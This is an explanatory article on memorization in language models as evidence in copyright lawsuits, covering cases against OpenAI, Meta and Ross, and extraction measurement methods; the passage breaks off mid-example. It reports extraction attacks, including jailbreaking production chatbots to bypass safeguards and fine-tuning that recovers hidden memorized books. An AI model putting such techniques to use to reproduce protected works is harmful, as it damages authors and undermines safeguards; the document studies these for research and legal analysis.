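# How copyright lawsuits shape the measurement of memorization in AI models

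## Memorization, copyright and the questions courts ask

A language model has memorized a piece of its training data when its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, encode that piece strongly enough that the model could reproduce it. Computer scientists worried about memorization before lawyers did, mostly because a model that can repeat its training data can also leak private information. Memorization has since become evidence in court. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that more than a hundred pending lawsuits allege that generative AI infringes copyright. Most of the suits challenge the copying of works for training, and a growing number also challenge the models' outputs.

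Lawsuits affect who measures memorization and why they measure it. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the company's expert searched the logs of 20 million real ChatGPT conversations for passages from the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert sent OpenAI's models more than 5.3 million prompts, most of them meant to elicit such passages. Outside researchers cannot normally see logs like these, so the case has produced evidence that they would otherwise lack. But each side had a reason to want a particular number, which raises the worry that litigation pulls researchers toward studying the properties that win cases. It is also unclear whether evidence gathered for a court can settle questions that AI safety depends on, such as whether a developer has really removed something from a model or which data went into it.

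### Training a model and sampling from it

Language models work on tokens, which are numbers standing for words or parts of words. A developer collects text, removes duplicates, converts the rest to tokens and cuts it into excerpts. The model's weights start as random numbers. At each step of training, the algorithm draws an excerpt, such as "drink red wine with", and the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. In the illustration OpenAI gave the court, "chicken" gets 35% and "beef" 20%. The algorithm compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows in the excerpt and adjusts the weights to make that word more probable next time.

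The size of a model's prediction error is called the loss, usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. If the right token was "beef" and the model gave it a probability of 20%, the loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. An adjustment that raises the probability to 25% lowers the loss to about 1.39. Training repeats this process millions of times on different excerpts.

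The model takes a prompt and computes a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The pick is usually a weighted random draw, so one prompt can lead to many different texts. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 99%, the full passage comes out about 61% of the time. At 50% per token, it comes out less than once in a quadrillion tries. Memorization is therefore a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how much of it counts.

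Anyone can compute these probabilities exactly for an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are available to download. A production model, which a company offers through its own service, comes with refusals and filters, so outsiders mostly see only the text that gets through.

Much memorization comes from repetition. A passage that hundreds of web pages quote shows up in many excerpts, and each one pushes the weights in the same direction. OpenAI concedes that this process does not distinguish a common idiom from a popular copyrighted passage. It also writes in its brief that the model "does not store any particular excerpt" during training and, three pages later, that researchers use "memorization" for the encoding of specific text sequences. These statements seem to conflict, but they are compatible if "store" means keeping a file that someone can look up. Lemley and Cooper agree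 that weights hold statistical relationships and are nothing like a familiar database, but they add that for memorized works those relationships are strong enough to regenerate the text. Whether the difference between keeping a file and encoding text in this way should matter in copyright law is still in dispute.

### Four terms and one example

Suppose hundreds of reviewers have quoted the first page of a novel and, after training, a model gives a very high probability to each successive word of that page. The model has memorized the page, and this is a property of its weights even if nobody ever prompts it.

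A researcher now gives the model the opening sentence, and the model continues with the next 200 words exactly as printed. Getting a model to output memorized training text, verbatim or nearly so, is called extraction. Extraction is the usual evidence of memorization, but a failed attempt does not rule memorization out, because the researcher may have chosen a poor prompt.

Then a student asks a chatbot for help with an essay on the novel, and the same 200 words appear in the answer. The litigants use "regurgitation" for this and any other reproduction of training text by a deployed system, whether or not someone set out to cause it. This broad usage makes regurgitation rates easy to misread. OpenAI introduces the term for a model that completes a passage from its opening words, "typically using customized settings for that purpose", but then reports a regurgitation rate for ordinary ChatGPT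 conversations. The first situation is a forced test, which uses prompts or settings chosen to make a model reproduce a given work. The second is everyday use, and the rate in one is weak evidence of the rate in the other.

Market substitution is the extent to which an output could replace the original for a buyer. The same amount of copying can do no commercial damage to one work and a good deal to another. A chatbot that recites the first 200 words of a novel is unlikely to stop anyone from buying it, but 200 words may be the whole of a song lyric or a short news item.

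### Fair use and the stages of a lawsuit

US law lets people copy protected work without permission in some circumstances, under a defence called fair use. The statute lists four factors for the judge to weigh.

- The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Courts ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original.
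- The nature of the copyrighted work. Fiction generally gets stronger protection than factual writing.
- The amount and substantiality of what the copier took, relative to the whole work. Training typically copies entire works while an output may show a few dozen words, so much depends on which copying the court counts.
- The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

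Courts have no formula for combining them. The defendant carries the burden of proof, but the owner must at least identify a market that the law recognizes.

Memorization is not itself a fair use factor, but it can affect how courts assess the factors, and lawyers disagree about how much. Lee (2025) told a US Senate hearing that a model which routinely regurgitates might fail the fair use test even for its training, because its guardrails were insufficient. On that view, a high enough rate of copied output could defeat the whole defence. The law professor Sag (2026), in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, also focuses on ordinary output, and argues that what "determined researchers" can extract with adversarial prompting is interesting science but mostly irrelevant to fair use. If Sag is right, much of the technical literature on extraction has little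 bearing on this defence, though it could still matter to the separate question of whether the weights are themselves a copy.

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over the documents, data and testimony that the other side requests. The authors obtained millions of ChatGPT logs this way. Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial. A judge may grant it when the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that could change the outcome. If such a dispute remains, the case goes to trial.

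### What a court can ask a technical expert

A copyright case can put four questions to an expert, and each needs a different measurement.

| Legal question | Property to measure |
|---|---|
| Was the work in the training data? | Training membership: whether the text was in the corpus, from the developer's records or by inference from the model's behaviour |
| Do the weights contain a copy? | Memorization: how probable the work's own text is under the model, and how much of it someone can extract |
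| Do outputs copy the work? | Regurgitation: how often matches occur and how long they run, under stated prompts, settings and filters |
| Does that harm the work's market? | Market substitution: sales or licences lost because buyers took the output instead |

Developers often concede the first question. For its motion in the book cases, OpenAI does not dispute that it used one or more of the 212 books that the plaintiffs say it infringed. It also acknowledges training GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on compilations from Library Genesis, a pirate library. When a developer makes no such concession, the best evidence is data provenance, the record of what data went into a model and where it came from. An outsider without those records has to fall back on membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data.

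Few courts have addressed the second question. Lemley and Cooper note that a German court and an English court have reached opposite results, on different models, and that US courts have not yet considered it. The early American plaintiffs made a cruder argument, that a model is an infringing derivative work simply because its developer trained it on their works, and judges generally rejected it. They didn't need to measure memorization to do so, because the claim would have covered every work in the training corpus equally.

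The opposing sides in the OpenAI litigation tend to answer different questions from this table. In the news publishers' part of the case, OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). Both numbers could be exactly right, because the publishers counted what went in while OpenAI counted what came out, and neither number can be worked out from the other.

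Market harm is the hardest of the four fair use factors to measure, partly because the parties disagree about which harms count. One theory is substitution by copying, in which the output contains the author's expression and readers use it instead of buying the book. Testing this theory requires comparing outputs with the original works. The other theory is dilution, in which large numbers of new machine-written books displace human-written ones without copying them. The authors rely heavily on dilution, and their brief describes "a torrent of AI-generated books of all types", according to the Authors Guild (2026). OpenAI replies that copyright does not protect against competition from new, non-infringing works, and Sag calls dilution a losing theory that would be impossible to prove. If a court accepted it anyway, the relevant evidence would be sales data, and a developer could lose on the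 fourth factor even if its model had memorized nothing.

### The cases from 2020 to December 2026

The oldest of the important cases began in 2020 and does not involve chatbots. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup, for copying headnotes, the short editorial summaries of points of law in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The generative AI suits began in 2023. *Training on Trial* (2026) gives the filing dates: Getty Images sued Stability AI on 3 February, the authors in *Tremblay* sued OpenAI on 28 June, the Authors Guild followed on 19 September, and The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI on 27 December.

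In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether training language models on copyrighted books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that it was, but he treated the acquisition of pirated copies separately and ruled against Anthropic on it. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* also found fair use, but emphasized that the plaintiffs had brought too little evidence about the market for their books, which leaves room for a later plaintiff to bring more. As Lee pointed out to the Senate, the plaintiffs in both cases failed to show that the model produced infringing copies of their works. The two decisions therefore give little guidance on how a court would treat strong evidence of regurgitation.

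On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit issued the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, and it ruled against the developer, Ross Intelligence (Law360, *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, many with questions built from Westlaw headnotes, and used them to train a search engine that it advertised as a direct competitor. The system was not generative and answered queries with passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns. Ross lost even though a test for regurgitated headnotes would presumably have found none.

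The measurement that mattered was of the training material. The trial judge compared each memo question with the headnote and with the underlying opinion. For 2,243 headnotes, the question was so close to the headnote, and so far from the opinion, that no reasonable juror could attribute the similarity to anything but copying. It is unclear how much of this applies to chatbots. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in pending generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

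The main pending case is *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. This multidistrict litigation brought a dozen related suits from different courts before one judge, Sidney Stein in Manhattan, in April 2025. The plaintiffs include The New York Times, the Daily News, The Intercept, Ziff Davis and a proposed class of book authors. Sag expects the ruling to be the first on language model training in the Second Circuit and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims. In the book cases, the models at issue range from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, so the evidence there describes systems that OpenAI has long since replaced.

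On 1 September 2026 the US Department of Justice urged Judge Stein to treat training as fair use, arguing that the law should separate training from any infringing outputs that come later, according to Sag. Three days later the authors, five news organizations, OpenAI and Microsoft moved for summary judgment. On 6 November the judge allowed 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from outsiders with an interest in the result. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists publishers' associations and Hollywood unions on the plaintiffs' side, and library associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation on the other. Briefing was complete by 24 November, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), and the next step is a hearing. As of early December 2026 Judge Stein has not ruled on fair use.

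In a related decision on 4 December, the Second Circuit revived a suit by the news site Raw Story, which accuses OpenAI of stripping titles, author names and other copyright information from its articles before training on them. The court held that the publisher had plausibly established its standing to sue and should have a chance to amend its complaint, according to Raw Story's report on its own case (Raw Story, 2026). The ruling does not address fair use. It depends on a process called "text extraction", which in this dispute means taking an article's words from a web page to build a training set, not recovering them from a model.

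## Extraction: how memorized text is measured

Extraction tests began in privacy research. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes an early method in which researchers planted artificial strings, called canaries, in a model's training data and measured how far the model had memorized each one after training. Canaries make for a clean experiment because the strings are unrelated to the task the model is supposed to learn. But only someone who controls the training data can plant them, and outsiders usually don't see a model until its developer has finished training it.

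### Attacks on finished models

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that outsiders could extract training data from GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. A model can reproduce some training passages word for word even if, on average, it predicts its training text only slightly better than text it has never seen. GPT-2's averages were that close, so many people at the time assumed that large models memorized very little.

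The team generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2 and ranked them in six ways by how likely they seemed to be memorized. One ranking used an ordinary file compressor. If GPT-2 gave a passage a high probability but the compressor could barely shrink it, repetition alone didn't explain the high probability, so memorization was more likely. The researchers picked 1,800 samples from near the top of the rankings, searched the web for each one, and had OpenAI check them against the training data. These checks confirmed that 604 were memorized. Most were mundane text such as news headlines, error logs and software licences, but 16 contained the contact details of private individuals.

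The 1,800 samples were the ones that looked most likely to be memorized, so the one-third hit rate measures how well the attack picked its candidates, not how much text GPT-2 had memorized.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, started instead from the training data. They used the GPT-Neo models, trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. They prompted each model with the beginning of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Researchers now call this discoverable extraction, and it has become the standard test in both research and the reports that developers publish with new models.

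Memorization rose steadily with model size, and a tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages a model completed by 19 percentage points. Passages that appeared more often in the training data were more likely to be extractable, although some with only a few copies were extractable too. Memorization also rose with prompt length. The largest model completed 33% of the test passages from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450 tokens, so a tester can roughly double the measured rate by pasting in more of the work.

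The researchers deliberately weighted this sample towards duplicated text, so the percentages show how memorization changes but are a poor guide to how common it is. They roughly estimated that a model with 6 billion parameters had memorized at least 1% of the whole Pile. They also gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had different training data. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. This makes it hard to argue that the larger models were simply better at guessing.

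Discoverable extraction needs the training text as a prompt, which an attacker may not have. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested how much could be extracted without it. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, at first seemed to have memorized almost nothing, because training it to act as an assistant had hidden the memorized text without removing it. When the team used a prompting method that disrupted its conversational style, it emitted training text 150 times as often. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 training examples, which they verified by matching the outputs against nine terabytes of web text. They estimated that a larger budget would yield over ten times as many.

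Plaintiffs in copyright suits have cited papers that report average memorization over a huge corpus, but such an average is weak evidence about any particular book. The standard test also gives only a yes or no for each passage, based on a single try.

### The probability of an exact continuation

The single try normally uses greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable next token. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example of memorization that this misses. They prompted a research model, Pythia 12B, with the start of a training passage. The greedy output matched the original for 36 tokens, but the correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so the software chose another and the output diverged from there. The standard test would record a failure, yet with ordinary random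 sampling the model produces the full passage verbatim 16.2% of the time.

Hayes and colleagues therefore measure a probability. They split a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, usually 50 tokens each, and run the whole passage through the model once. The researcher reads off the probability that the model gives to each correct token of the suffix. The product of these 50 numbers is p, the probability that the model continues the prefix with the exact suffix:

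p = P(s₁ | prefix) × P(s₂ | prefix, s₁) × … × P(s₅₀ | prefix, s₁, …, s₄₉)

This method takes about as much compute as one greedy attempt because the researcher doesn't have to generate any text. It requires access to the token probabilities, so most of this work uses open-weight models.

The value of p also depends on the sampling settings. The studies of books described below use top-k sampling with k = 40. At each step, the software keeps only the 40 most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. If any token of the suffix falls outside the top 40, p is exactly zero.

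Now suppose that someone sends the same prefix n times and that the tries are independent. Each try misses the suffix with probability 1 − p, so all n tries miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The suffix appears at least once in every other case. For the chance of that to reach some chosen confidence q, we need

1 − (1 − p)^n ≥ q

or, equivalently, (1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − q. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(1 − q). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

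n ≥ ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

If p = 0.01 and q = 0.9, then ln(0.1) is about −2.3026 and ln(0.99) is about −0.01005. Their ratio is about 229.1, which rounds up to n = 230. The passage appears once per hundred tries on average, but there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in the first hundred. For the same 90% confidence, a passage with p = 0.5 needs only 4 tries and one with p = 0.001 needs 2,302.

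Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by sampling 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the passages appeared about as often as the formula predicts. They decline to say how small n must be before a passage counts as extractable, because that depends on what is at stake. An attacker who wants a credit card number can test every candidate, so one success in a thousand tries is a serious leak. Someone who wants to read a novel for free cannot easily tell which of a thousand outputs is the real text.

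### Counting near-verbatim copies

An exact-match test fails if the model changes a single comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Meta's Llama 1 13B produces the exact suffix 14.3% of the time. It produces its greedy output, a slightly altered version of the same text, 14.8% of the time, but the exact measure does not count it.

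Under one definition, a continuation is near-verbatim if at most five token insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn it into the original. There are far too many such continuations to add up their probabilities one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants with just one or two substitutions. Sampling from the model and counting the near matches is possible, but a reliable estimate for a passage with a probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples.

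Their solution adapts beam search, an old method that builds a continuation one token at a time while keeping several candidates, in this case 20. At each step, the software extends each candidate with its 40 most probable next tokens, which gives 800, and keeps the 20 with the highest total probability. After the last token, it returns all 800 with their exact probabilities. The researchers discard those that are more than five edits from the original and add up the probabilities of the rest. The sum is a lower bound because the search may have dropped other near-verbatim versions.

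The search works well on memorized text because the right token is nearly always at or near the top of the model's list. A 50-token continuation with a total probability of 0.1% can differ from the model's first choice at no more than nine positions, so the search will probably not prune it. The search takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples. For the *Gatsby* passage, it gives a probability of at least 71.6% for a near-verbatim copy, five times the probability of an exact copy.

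How much the choice of measure matters depends on the text and the model. The researchers tested OLMo 2 32B, whose developers publish its training data, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from that data. The standard greedy test extracted 0.61% of them. Computing exact probabilities raised this to 1.42%, and including near-verbatim copies raised it to 2.57%. The choice of measure alone changed the reported rate by a factor of about four. The rates for articles written after the model's training stayed close to zero.

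For *Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B, the near-verbatim measure added 1,606 passages to those found by the exact measure. In 1,289 of these, the exact suffix had a probability of zero, but the probability of a near-verbatim copy was as high as 86%. The differences were typically as trivial as a space after a dash. A court comparing texts would presumably not care about such a space, so the near-verbatim figure seems better for copyright purposes.

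### Memorization varies from book to book

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measures memorization of specific works, because average rates can hide large differences between books. Meta trained its Llama models on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from that collection, but it had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984*.

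The revised study tests 14 models on 200 books from Books3. The researchers drew 100 of the books at random and picked the other 100 by hand, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by the authors suing Meta in *Kadrey*. For each book, they took a window of 100 tokens, computed the probability of its second half given its first, then moved the window forward ten characters and repeated the process. *The Great Gatsby* yields roughly 27,000 overlapping windows. The researchers overlapped the windows because nobody outside the developer knows how the training process divided the text.

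A 50-token suffix counts as extracted if the model's probability of generating it is at least 0.1%. This is a demanding threshold, because the model must give the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of 87% across all 50 tokens. In one novel published after Llama 3.1 was trained, the most probable suffix, excluding the copyright notice and popular quotes, was about 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold. Coverage is the share of a book's characters that lie inside at least one extracted suffix.

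Three models trained on Books3 gave very different results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, p ≥ 1% | *Harry Potter*, p ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 1% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
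| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

At the study's 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B reaches about 96.3% coverage of *Harry Potter*, but for both Llama models in the table, coverage of most of the 200 books is below 2%. For a middle group of books, coverage depends heavily on the model. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* is 49.1% with Llama 3.1 70B but only 3.9% with DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% with Qwen 2.5 72B, which are about the same size.

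Popularity is part of the explanation, since quotations from famous books appear all over the web. Models that otherwise memorized little of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* still reproduced the same two regions of it, both of which contain widely copied quotes. But popularity can't explain why newer Llama models memorized more of the same books than older models of similar size. Meta presumably changed something about how it trained them. The researchers mention removing duplicates from the training data as one choice that affects memorization, so developers have some control over how much their models memorize.

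Low coverage also doesn't prove that a model has memorized little. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* is about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. For other books, the longer prefixes uncovered almost nothing, so the extra context alone can't make a model reproduce arbitrary text.

The results for authors who are suing cause problems for both sides. Coverage of *Sandman Slim* stays below 0.4% on every model tested. Most of the other books by the *Kadrey* plaintiffs also show very little memorization, but Llama 3.1 70B memorized much of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The extent of memorization varies even among Coates's books. For most of the plaintiffs' books, a better test would probably not have produced the evidence of copied output that their case lacked, but for Coates's it might have. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class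 actions are a poor fit for claims about memorization, because a class action needs facts that all the authors share, and the central fact, how much a model memorized, differs from book to book.

#### Regenerating a whole book

A model with high coverage may still not recite a book from start to finish. The sliding-window test supplies a new piece of the real text for every suffix, so anyone using it to copy a novel would already need at least half of the novel. The researchers therefore tested recitation more directly with *Harry Potter* and Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model the first few words of chapter one and used beam search to generate 50 tokens at a time, feeding the output back in as the next prompt. They otherwise intervened only to insert the next chapter heading whenever the model would have stopped at the end of a chapter.

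The output was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitalization and the marking of italics, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. Because beam search involves no randomness, anyone with the same model and settings can reproduce the result. This is the extreme case among the books tested, but it refutes the claim that a model's weights contain only general statistical patterns, at least for this model and this book.

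The formula for n assumes random sampling, so it doesn't apply to beam search. A passage with p = 0.1% takes a thousand random tries on average, but Cooper and colleagues report that beam search can often produce a near-verbatim version of such a passage in one try. People who run an open-weight model themselves can choose beam search, but users of a company's chatbot generally can't.

#### Memorized but out of reach

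A passage can be far too improbable for anyone to extract by sampling and still be much more probable than it would be without memorization. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore separate whether a passage is memorized from whether it can be extracted. They compare each book with a later book by the same author that the model cannot have trained on. After removing quotations from older sources, they set the threshold for memorization at the highest probability the model gives to any passage of the later book.

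These thresholds are tiny. For *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B, 68.5% of the book is above the threshold and so counts as memorized, but the least likely of these passages have probabilities of around 10⁻²¹. By the formula above, seeing one with 95% confidence would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries, which at a thousand tries per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 tries per passage, only 12.3% of the book can be extracted word for word, or 18.7% if near-verbatim copies count.

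An expert could truthfully tell a court that the model has memorized 68.5% of the novel, or that a very persistent user could extract 12.3% of it. The first figure bears on whether the weights contain a copy, while the second is closer to what the model outputs in use, although 100,000 tries per passage goes far beyond ordinary use. Cooper and colleagues propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for passages that pass both tests. Nasr and colleagues used the same term for anything an attacker can extract without access to the training data, so older and newer papers that report it measure different things.

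### Extraction from production models

The open-weight results come from models that continue a text without refusals or filters. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four production models between mid-August and mid-September 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. All four are now well behind their developers' current models. The researchers tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them under US copyright, and chose mainly titles that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized heavily. Gemini and Grok complied with direct requests, but Claude and GPT-4.1 required a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards.

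Without token probabilities, the researchers could only compare the output with the book. Their measure, near-verbatim recall, is the share of the book's words that appear in the output in long matching passages and in the right order. The software first finds runs of identical words. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards any still shorter than 20 words, then joins again across gaps of up to ten words and discards any shorter than 100. Only the matching words count towards the total. The 100-word minimum is strict, since the usual 50-token suffix is only about 38 words long. The measure can also miss real copying, because it ignores passages that appear out of order.

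The best runs gave these results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, with *The Hobbit* for comparison. The costs are for the main stage of extraction.

| Model | Share of *Harry Potter* recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost | Longest passage of *The Hobbit* (words) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 | 8,835 | $134.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 | 571 | $0.52 |
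| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 | 1,816 | $23.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 | 205 | $0.16 |

*Harry Potter* was unusual here too, as most combinations of book and model yielded 10% or less of the book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94% of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, and two in the public domain, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. For one of the 13 books, the romance novel *The Duchess War*, the procedure failed at the first step on all four models. It also failed at that step on all four for a novel published in July 2025, which the researchers had included as a check because none of the models could have trained on it.

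A small percentage of a book can still be thousands of words. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* extracted from Grok 3 comes to about 3,700 words, and the 4.0% of *Harry Potter* extracted from GPT-4.1 comes to about 3,200.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of the four models. They tuned the settings separately for each model, and each figure comes from a single run. With Gemini, changing two sampling settings greatly changed how much of *Harry Potter* they extracted. The 4.0% figure for GPT-4.1 mostly reflects refusals, since the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. When the researchers restarted at the beginning of every chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more. The 4.0% is therefore evidence that OpenAI's safeguards worked better against this procedure, but it is a poor measure of how much of the book the weights encode.

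The cost of extraction matters for the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. Extraction is unlikely to replace sales of *Harry Potter* if a reader must spend $120 and bypass a safety system to get a slightly flawed copy. This argument is weaker for Gemini, which produced three quarters of the book for $2.44 without a jailbreak, though pirate sites remain an easier source.

All these scores count only text that closely matches the original. GPT-4.1 scored 0% on *A Game of Thrones*, but its output retold the prologue in different words, with the same characters meeting the same pale figures among the trees. Ahmed and colleagues saw similar retellings from all four models and did not try to measure them. Copyright can protect against more than near-verbatim copying, so a model with an extraction score of zero may still produce infringing text.

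## How long a match must be, and what controls rule out chance

Most extraction studies count a match only if it runs for at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Ahmed and colleagues ignored matches under 100 words. Researchers use these minimums because a good language model can reproduce short stretches of a book it wasn't trained on. The minimums don't come from copyright law.

Suppose a model guesses each next word of an unfamiliar novel correctly one time in four. It will match five words in a row about once in a thousand tries, but 37 words in a row only about once in 2 × 10²² tries. Real text varies more in how predictable it is. A model can continue a numbered list for hundreds of tokens without having memorized it, while a run of ten very unusual words might be decent evidence of memorization. So 50 tokens is a rule of thumb. Researchers can check how well it works with a negative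 control, which is the same test on text that was not in the training data, where any matches are false positives.

Cooper and colleagues ran a negative control on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the model's training cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether its greedy output matched the next 10 or 50 tokens exactly.

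| Length of match | Rate on training passages | False-positive rate, from later passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, the false-positive rate is about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. An expert who tested only the training passages would report an extraction rate of 7.54% and attribute all of it to memorization. At 50 tokens, the false-positive rate falls to 0.04%, all from a single passage whose text turned out to be in the training data.

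A researcher who has token probabilities can use a better test than a fixed match length. Cooper and colleagues rank the unseen passages by the probability the model gives them, and count a training passage as memorized only if it scores higher than nearly all of them. With 5,000 unseen passages and a tolerated false-positive rate of 0.1%, a training passage must beat the fifth-highest score. At that rate, 2.64% of training passages count as memorized with 50-token suffixes, but only 1.06% with 10-token suffixes. Short suffixes produce far more matches, but so many unseen passages also match that few of the matches are evidence of memorization. As with any extraction test, a passage that fails may still be memorized.

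### Where false positives come from

A model's output can match a text it hasn't memorized because the matching words are a common phrase or because the text was in the prompt. If a chatbot repeats a sentence when asked, the user learns nothing about its training data. Cooper and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from outside it, and it copied both kinds at the same rate.

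Published methods can fail in the same way. One searches for a prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter. With Llama 2 13B, this method succeeds on the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line about missing every shot you don't take. Cooper and colleagues found that it also succeeds on something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after Llama 2's training ended. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but the method's success isn't evidence that it did.

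Quotations cause a different mistake. Suzanne Collins's novel *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". A model that reproduces those lines really has memorized them, but it could have learned them from any copy of the poem, so the match is not evidence that it trained on Collins's novel.

### *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

Match length and leakage from prompts are both central to a dispute about *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). The paper's experiments use fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. OpenAI and Google offer fine-tuning as a service for some of their models.

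The researchers cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o write a plot summary of each, about half as long as the excerpt. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn summaries back into the original text. For 30 of the test books, the fine-tuning data consisted of other books by the same author. The other 51 test books were by 32 authors other than Haruki Murakami, whose novels were the only fine-tuning data. Each model received a summary of each excerpt from a book outside its fine-tuning data and tried 100 times to reproduce the excerpt. Testing three models on 81 books gave 243 book-model pairs.

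After fine-tuning, GPT-4o produced 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games* in one output, though it had never matched more than 26 words in a row before. DeepSeek produced 406 from Joan Didion's *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*. The prompts contained summaries but no long passages from the books. Neither coincidence nor a much shorter summary can explain a match of 467 words. These results are strong evidence that the models had memorized the passages during their original training and that, as in the earlier attack on ChatGPT, training to act as an assistant had hidden them without removing them.

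The paper is better known for its claim that the models reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. This figure is a coverage score, which counts every run of five or more matching words, so it is much weaker evidence than the long passages. The abstract gives both results in the same sentence, and readers can easily mistake them for one finding. IBTimes UK's *Researchers Challenge OpenAI Defence After Claiming ChatGPT Can Output Near-Verbatim Copies* reported that the method can extract up to 90% of copyrighted books in near-verbatim form.

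#### A small example of the score

Suppose that an entire book consists of these 30 words:

> Mara locked the shop at six and walked down to the harbour, where her brother was mending a net. He did not look up when she sat down beside him.

The summary in the prompt is "Mara shuts the shop and goes to the harbour. Her brother, mending a net, won't look up."

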